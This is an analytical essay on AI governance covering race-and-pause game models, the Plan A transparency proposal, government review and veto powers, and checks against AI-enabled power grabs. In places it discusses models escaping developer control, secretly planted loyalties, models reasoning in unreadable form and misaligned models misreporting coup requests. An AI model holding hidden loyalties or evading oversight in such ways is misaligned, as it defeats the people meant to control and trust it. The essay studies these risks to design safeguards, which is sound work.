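Whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, it works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather try to win, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. High stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts whatever the lead, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

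One side does not always need to see everything the other does. A laggard may decide against secret research because it is expensive and an accident could expose it. A leader can share knowledge on a fixed schedule, so the laggard does not need to know when the leader discovers something new.

The pact takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb demanded something in return, and the final Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

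It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from the exchange, since alliances also protected many countries that gave up the bomb. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

For AI, the pact has a serious drawback as a protection against power grabs, because it reduces racing by settling who will win. The laggard gets useful older technology, but the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and nobody else has a comparable system to use as a check on the leader. This would suit a leader that wanted exclusive access, so the pact would need strict limits on what the leader's own government and companies could do with the breakthrough.

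### When a pause serves a state's own interest

A mutual pause would not require choosing a winner. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing and pausing, where pausing means taking every precaution. A state that pauses can still win, but it is slower. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it raced and no chance if it paused.

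A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C. P is the chance that a state wins when both make the same choice, and B measures the speed gained by racing. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause anyway when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(eᴮ − 1)(1 − P) − 1.

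For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with B = 1.5, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. If the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times that value, both pause even without an agreement. Between these thresholds, each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause, so a way to verify that the other is pausing could lead both to do so.

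A check on power grabs could make a pause easier by reducing what the winner gains. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

The thresholds also depend on how hard alignment is. If racing carries a 2% risk instead of 15%, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.5, so states need to fear a worse disaster before they will agree to pause. The second threshold falls from 8.9 to 4.4, because a racer in this model gains less speed when it gives up less safety.

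The same equations give the effect of restraint by only one side. In the unequal race below, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Who pauses | Chance that the pausing state wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state | – | 15.0% |
| One of two equal states | 18% | 12.3% |
| Only the leader in an unequal race | 62% | 5.7% |
| Only the laggard in an unequal race | 3% | 14.6% |
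| Both states | – | 0% |

Restraining only the laggard achieves almost nothing. Restraining only the leader cuts the risk of disaster by more than half, but it raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. People might accept that trade-off if they fear loss of control more than they fear the laggard's government.

If loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader in this race will pause voluntarily and the trailing developer will race. That could describe a careful company with a large lead, but it is little help when developers are nearly level.

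Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once and that real governments do not act as a single person. A president facing an election may care more about the next year than about the country's long-term interest. The result also depends on how much harm leaders think a loss of control would cause. Surveys and public statements suggest that concern has grown since 2023, but they are weak evidence of what a government would give up to avoid the danger.

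### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for binding all developers is Plan A, released in July by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Kokotajlo works (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains how the agreement would work without either side trusting the other. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and searches for large data centres, then move the chips to licensed sites where each country's inspectors could see what the other was doing.

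The project expects the search to find 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a secret programme running on the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement would work for only a limited time, because better chips and methods would gradually make secret work easier.

Existing companies would continue to train and sell models at the licensed sites. The two countries would cap model capabilities and raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at about the level of the best human experts and use models at that level to work on alignment. The blogger thinks China might accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

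The inspectors would need monitoring equipment, which the blogger says would take one or two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed new hardware. If work had begun when Plan A appeared, the equipment would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher falls in the same period, so even a prompt start might leave little time.

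### Opening up the research

The plan's central rule, total research transparency, would require frontier developers to publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments as they worked. They would keep the weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details secret.

The plan separates research data centres, where models are developed, from those that run finished models for customers. A research centre could send out only about a megabyte of data per second, and a public database would record everything that went in or out. Anyone could buy computing power in a research centre and experiment on unfinished models, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

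Astral Codex Ten says the limit on outgoing data would make stealing the weights over the network take decades, but this is true only of enormous models. At a megabyte per second, a terabyte takes less than 12 days to transfer, so the weights would have to fill hundreds of terabytes. For smaller models, security would depend on people noticing the theft in the public record.

Sharing discoveries immediately would remove much of the reward for making them first. One example in the plan is research into models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers think this would be dangerous, but each company has a reason to try it in case a rival does. With total transparency, a company would see any serious attempt by a rival and would gain little from trying it first. If only government auditors could see the research, the company might still hope for a private advantage and would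 have a motive to persuade the auditors that the method was safe.

Openness would also make cheating riskier. A company planning a forbidden training run might guess what a few overworked auditors would check, but it could not predict every analysis that rivals, academics and the public might run on its records.

Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that this would make rules much easier to enforce. Developers would not have to define every possible violation in advance, because informed outsiders could object when a company broke the spirit of a rule. She thinks researchers at competing companies would be especially good at raising these objections, since they have the knowledge and the motive.

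She has seen in her own work what outsiders currently miss. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, her team had to justify each question to the companies by linking it to misalignment. The team could not just ask a company to describe its training in detail, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

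Secret loyalties would also be harder to plant. American and Chinese monitors would track every step of training, and outsiders could check the published record if a model behaved suspiciously. A US president could not order a company to hide a loyalty unless the Chinese monitors missed it or agreed to keep quiet. Cotra, too, thinks total transparency would make secret loyalties much harder to insert.

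The plan's designers go further and say it would practically eliminate the threat. That seems too strong, because nobody could directly inspect the weights or the withheld training data, which are the most obvious places to hide a loyalty.

Under the plan, it would also be easier to see how companies build models than how people use them. Companies would log work in dangerous fields, such as research related to engineered pandemics. Much ordinary commercial use would remain private, although only models behind the frontier could run without any records. So a politician or an executive who asked for help with a propaganda campaign might attract no attention. Wide access would at least give opponents similar models, though not necessarily as many chips to run them on.

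### What openness would cost

Developers would lose most of their trade secrets, and secret programmes would benefit from whatever the developers published. The plan compares four arrangements and roughly estimates how much new algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research sites | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and results | 67% |
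| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, perhaps with parts removed | 47% |
| Sealed sites | Finished models; researchers may not leave | 14% |
| A halt to large-scale research | No new methods to reveal | – |

The designers say they are not security experts, so the exact figures mean little. But even the filtered version would leak a lot, because researchers remember what they have learned when they go home. Preventing this would mean confining researchers to the sites and trusting a small group that nobody outside could properly supervise, which would considerably weaken protection against a power grab.

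*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes something closer to a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while people continued to use existing AI. This would reveal fewer secrets than Plan A but would delay more of the benefits if alignment turned out to be easy.

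The United States would lose more than China under total transparency because it has more secrets to share. Cotra writes that it would give up a huge part of its lead, and that its advantage in chips would probably shrink too. She adds that the government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to hand over extremely valuable property. Companies might also avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results.

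The pact in *The IAEA Solution* also lets the leader hand over one discovery at a time and stop if the laggard cheats. Under Plan A, the leader shares its research with everyone and cannot take back what it has published. Astral Codex Ten points out that the US–Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

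If Plan A collapsed early, the United States and China might be nearly level and well informed about each other. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take little care in those conditions. The joint limit on capabilities is essential because openness without it could produce a very close race.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the plan's enforcement methods would keep the peace. The plan would deter cheating by putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could destroy them. Friedman warns that each government might seize or attack these sites during a false alarm for fear of losing its own first. He accepts that large data centres are relatively easy to observe, but thinks this does little to make the politics easier.

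Governments could develop ways to verify such an agreement before deciding whether to sign it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends a consortium of US officials and companies to build and test the technology. Cotra expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Companies would keep more of their secrets under that system, so they would also keep more of the reward for getting ahead.

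## When the overseer is the one who might seize power

Only a government can force every developer in a country to admit auditors or keep to a common limit, so it can reduce racing in a way that no single company can. But whoever runs the government controls this power, and Forethought lists heads of state and military officials, alongside the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Under many of the proposed checks, warnings go to these same people, so a warning might reach only the person it is about.

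### Knowing, vetoing and directing

The risk depends largely on which powers the government has. A power to know lets officials see facts about a model, such as its test results and who uses it. A power to veto lets them stop a company from training, using or releasing the model. A power to direct lets them decide what the model does, including whose orders it follows.

| Power | Effect on reckless racing | Effect on a company's power grab | Effect on a leader's power grab |
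|---|---|---|---|
| To know | Exposes skipped tests but cannot require them | Makes a plot harder to hide | Little danger, unless officials also get to use the model |
| To veto | Strong, if it covers every developer and internal use | Can stop a plot that officials know about | Lets the leader favour friends and punish critics |
| To direct | Depends on what the leader wants | Takes control away from the executives | Can give the leader a loyal AI workforce |

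A veto does the most to slow a race, because officials can stop a company from using a model until it has finished its tests. Knowledge is second, because officials who discover a skipped test can only publicise it or ask the company to run it. Knowledge does the most to prevent power grabs, partly because many people can hold it at once without interfering with one another, followed by a veto and then a power to direct.

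A leader with the power to direct AI developers could end a race by ordering them all to slow down, but could also order them to speed up. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that President Trump called off the first signing of an AI order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that he has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

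In practice, a power granted for oversight can give officials other powers. Officials who receive a model for testing can also use it. If the model finds unknown software flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview did, an intelligence agency with a month's early access could spend that month exploiting them. Officials with the power to delay a release could demand something in return for allowing it. Even a short delay is a serious threat. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that a new model has only a few months to earn high margins before competitors catch up.

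*Radical Optionality* recommends that governments prepare to regulate by building strong institutions, securing the information they would need and giving regulators flexible powers. It predicts that this would place very little burden on AI companies. The advice about information fits the ranking above. Flexible powers help an honest regulator deal with surprises, but they are riskier because they also give a dishonest leader more room to stretch the law.

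### The secret rules for reviewing new models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Formally, the order only gave the government a way to learn about the models. Compliance was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August. They told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. It was still secret on 10 September, so outsiders did not know what standards a model had to meet. CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI volunteered that it had submitted its Astra model,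 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in writing to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had briefed selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Semafor adds that companies might not volunteer for a review they know so little about, which would limit any protection it gave against rushed development.

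The government has good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what they miss. That does not justify hiding who decides, what happens to a model that fails, or which officials may use a model during its review. If those rules were public, a developer could see that its competitors faced the same review, and everyone could see when an official changed or ignored them. The White House Accord is public, but Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* finds that it makes the companies' duties clear without explaining when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene.

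### The order against Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration used something much closer to a veto. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter cited export-control laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

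Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off. It said that the apparent cause, a way around Fable's safeguards, had revealed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

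Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales and was already fighting the administration in court. The government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it overreacted. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile analysis from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

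The order probably did little to slow the race, because it restricted one company's models and did not stop American employees from using them. It could also have made internal use harder to monitor. Ball has written that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, so barring them would have left far fewer people able to notice misuse.

Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. The government approved a wider launch in early July. The think tank argues that these steps, together with the secret framework, amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. It imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election while refusing the Democrats access, or a president holding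 back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but without public rules it would be hard to tell if it had.

An access order can also affect the race between countries, because a government that sees the US government cut off every foreigner in one evening has more reason to want its own frontier models. A later opinion article in Business Standard reports that Chinese officials were considering export bans on their best models, though it leaves open whether their motive was security or economic nationalism.

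### A veto that needs a judge

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. To suspend a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

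The draft gives officials much more power to obtain information than to veto companies' decisions. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would require AI companies to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would assess the companies periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

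Requiring a judge's approval could make a veto acceptable to people who disagree about alignment. In the earlier example, the risk of a power grab is 10% if alignment is easy, and the risk of loss of control is 30% if it is hard. Suppose a veto held by the president alone cuts the risk of loss of control by 25% but raises the risk of a power grab by 40%. If the veto also needed a judge's approval, it might cut the risk of loss of control by 20%, because the judge would sometimes wrongly refuse to approve it, and raise the risk of a power grab by only 5%. These percentages are invented.

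| Probability of the easy case | Change in total risk, president alone | Change in total risk, with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −4.05 points | −4.05 points |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| 0.8 | +1.7 | −0.8 |

Adding the judge makes the veto useful rather than harmful for someone who expects alignment to be easy, without reducing its benefit for someone who expects alignment to be hard. But this depends on how strict the legal test is. If the test were so strict that the veto cut the risk of loss of control by only 5%, the benefit for the person who expects alignment to be hard would fall from 4.05 points to 0.9.

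Anthropic's test looks very strict. Skipping a month of testing makes a model's behaviour less certain, but that does not prove imminent danger, and it may even leave the government with less evidence to show a judge. The independent evaluators would fill part of that gap if they arrived before the company had used the model for long. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. That bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

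Like the state laws, the draft covers power grabs poorly, because propaganda and blackmail fit none of its three categories. It would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which send information to state officials whom the president does not control. Under the draft, incident reports would go to the Commerce Department. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticises the draft for concentrating regulatory power in one agency. The draft is better designed to stop an official from misusing a veto than to warn other people about that official, which is unsurprising because the government had recently forced Anthropic to shut down two models.

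### Ball's objection to licensing

A licensing law would go further than the draft and require developers to get permission for every frontier model. Ball argues against licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He thinks no single agency could understand all the risks of such a general technology, and that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on the agency. His main objection is that licensing is "too deep a concentration of power" over something so fundamental. He wrote this before joining OpenAI, which would need the licences. The Fable order, which came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, strengthened his argument.

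One reply is that private control concentrates power too. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Mounk tells Ball that people do not want a government to control technology that could watch all its citizens, but also do not want a few private individuals to control technology that might break into nuclear weapons programmes. Mounk thinks nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI because a president cannot use a bomb to manipulate voters at home. Without licensing, a handful of executives decide who gets a dangerous capability, as happened when Anthropic chose its partners for Mythos.

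Ball still wants oversight of those executives, through national transparency rules, government testing for security risks, and a network of private organisations that inspect developers and verify their claims. In the terms used above, he would spread the power to know and largely do without a veto. This would work well if alignment is easy, since publicity does much to prevent a plot. But if alignment is hard, the inspectors might find that a company was about to use a dangerous model and have no way to stop it.

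Ball's objection is strongest against an agency that can refuse a licence for any reason, in secret and for as long as it likes. The objection would be weaker if the agency had to apply published criteria, decide by a deadline and defend refusals in court. US law might require some of these safeguards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that due process would oblige the government to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. Once a developer had that interest, officials would find it harder to block the model without a fair procedure.

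Even government testing could concentrate power if it stayed inside the intelligence agencies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) reports Ball's warning that classified testing could lead to the government controlling who gets access to frontier models.

### Dividing the government's power

Reports could go to the legislature as well as the executive. Forethought recommends including several representatives from each major party among the recipients and giving the legislature its own technical staff, so that it does not have to rely on the president's experts. Confidential briefings would let the president's opponents learn what he knows without revealing it to rival developers. The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a model, but he would have to disclose the action, courts could review it, and Congress might be able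 to overturn it.

Briefings alone may achieve little. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall that in 2023 the Senate held nine private forums on AI, which technology executives attended but the press and public could not. They partly blame this secrecy for the failure of later bills, because few people understood their purpose. The Senate that returns in January 2027 will have a Democratic majority, with more reason to question a Republican president than his own party had. Legislators could hear dangerous technical details in private and still hold public hearings on who has access to a model and why.

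Independent auditors can help only if the government cannot silence them. Under Anthropic's draft, auditors would register with the Commerce Department. If the department could also revoke their registration, an auditor that embarrassed the president might lose its business. Several auditors that reported to Congress as well as the department would be harder to pressure.

Rules on the government's own use of AI address the power to direct. Forethought proposes forbidding the use of government AI for partisan interests and preventing any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, and judges might hold a veto. Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would need careful testing, since a misaligned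 model could raise false alarms or fail to report a real request.

Telling AI to obey the law would not be enough. Ball told Mounk that US agencies can legally buy and analyse data about citizens, and that until recently the cost of human analysts limited how many people they could watch. AI agents remove that limit without any change in the law. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and when talks broke down it labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

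The dispute also shows a weakness in buying AI from several suppliers. Buying from several protects an army against a secret loyalty that one company builds into its AI, but not against a leader who chooses only suppliers that accept his terms. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the Pentagon is phasing out its Anthropic contracts by the end of the year. If each company sets its own limits, the company with the fewest has an advantage in competing for contracts, much as a developer that skips tests has an advantage in a race. A law could remove that advantage by imposing the same limits on every supplier.

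Congress would struggle to write all those limits in advance. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that putting AI into government involves many separate choices, and proposes that the legislature approve or reject major deployments. Legislators would then see a system before officials depended on it, though a majority loyal to the president might approve whatever he asked for.

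### Would the checks survive?

A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these checks. Forethought accepts that he could remove many of them, but gives several reasons to think they would still substantially reduce the risk.

Some checks cannot be removed by one person. A company can build its terms of service into a model so that it refuses forbidden orders from anyone, and a legislature can keep asking questions after a president tells it to stop. The Pentagon dispute partly supports this argument. Officials could not make Anthropic drop its restrictions, but they could switch to other suppliers. Court rulings were mixed. LawAI notes that a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, but News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that an appeals court refused in April to pause the supply chain designation.

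Forethought also expects a check to last longer if it imposes little burden and people understand why it exists. A leader who wants to abolish a burdensome rule can say that it is holding the country back. A president can always make this argument against checks that slow developers down by citing competition with China. A 30-day wait before internal use would be easier to attack than a log of who used a model. The checks that reduce haste the most may therefore be the first to be abolished.

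Another reason is that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. A president who never has sole use of a superhuman AI strategist may never form a plan to seize power. Nobody can test this directly, but it fits the accounts in which people drift towards a power grab through a series of convenient exceptions.

Finally, Forethought argues that powerful people should want these protections because none of them can be sure who would win. Even a president who feels fairly sure, because he already controls the review of new models, has a reason to want them. He will leave office, and a secret power over AI companies would pass to his successor, who may belong to the other party.

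Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that governments have usually taken control of technologies that threatened their authority, and that AI could help them keep that control. A government with the best models could use them to watch other developers, track advanced chips and widen its own lead. Leicht does not think officials are planning this, and sees recent restrictions as hurried reactions to real dangers. He expects more restrictions, and wants to divide the resulting power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outsiders.

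If he is right, checks will be much easier to establish before a government has far better AI than everyone else. It also matters whether people would notice if the checks were removed. The public learned of the Fable order the same day because Anthropic announced it, and the government lifted the order within three weeks. If officials rewrote the unpublished review framework to favour one company or party, people outside the briefings would have no earlier version to compare it with.
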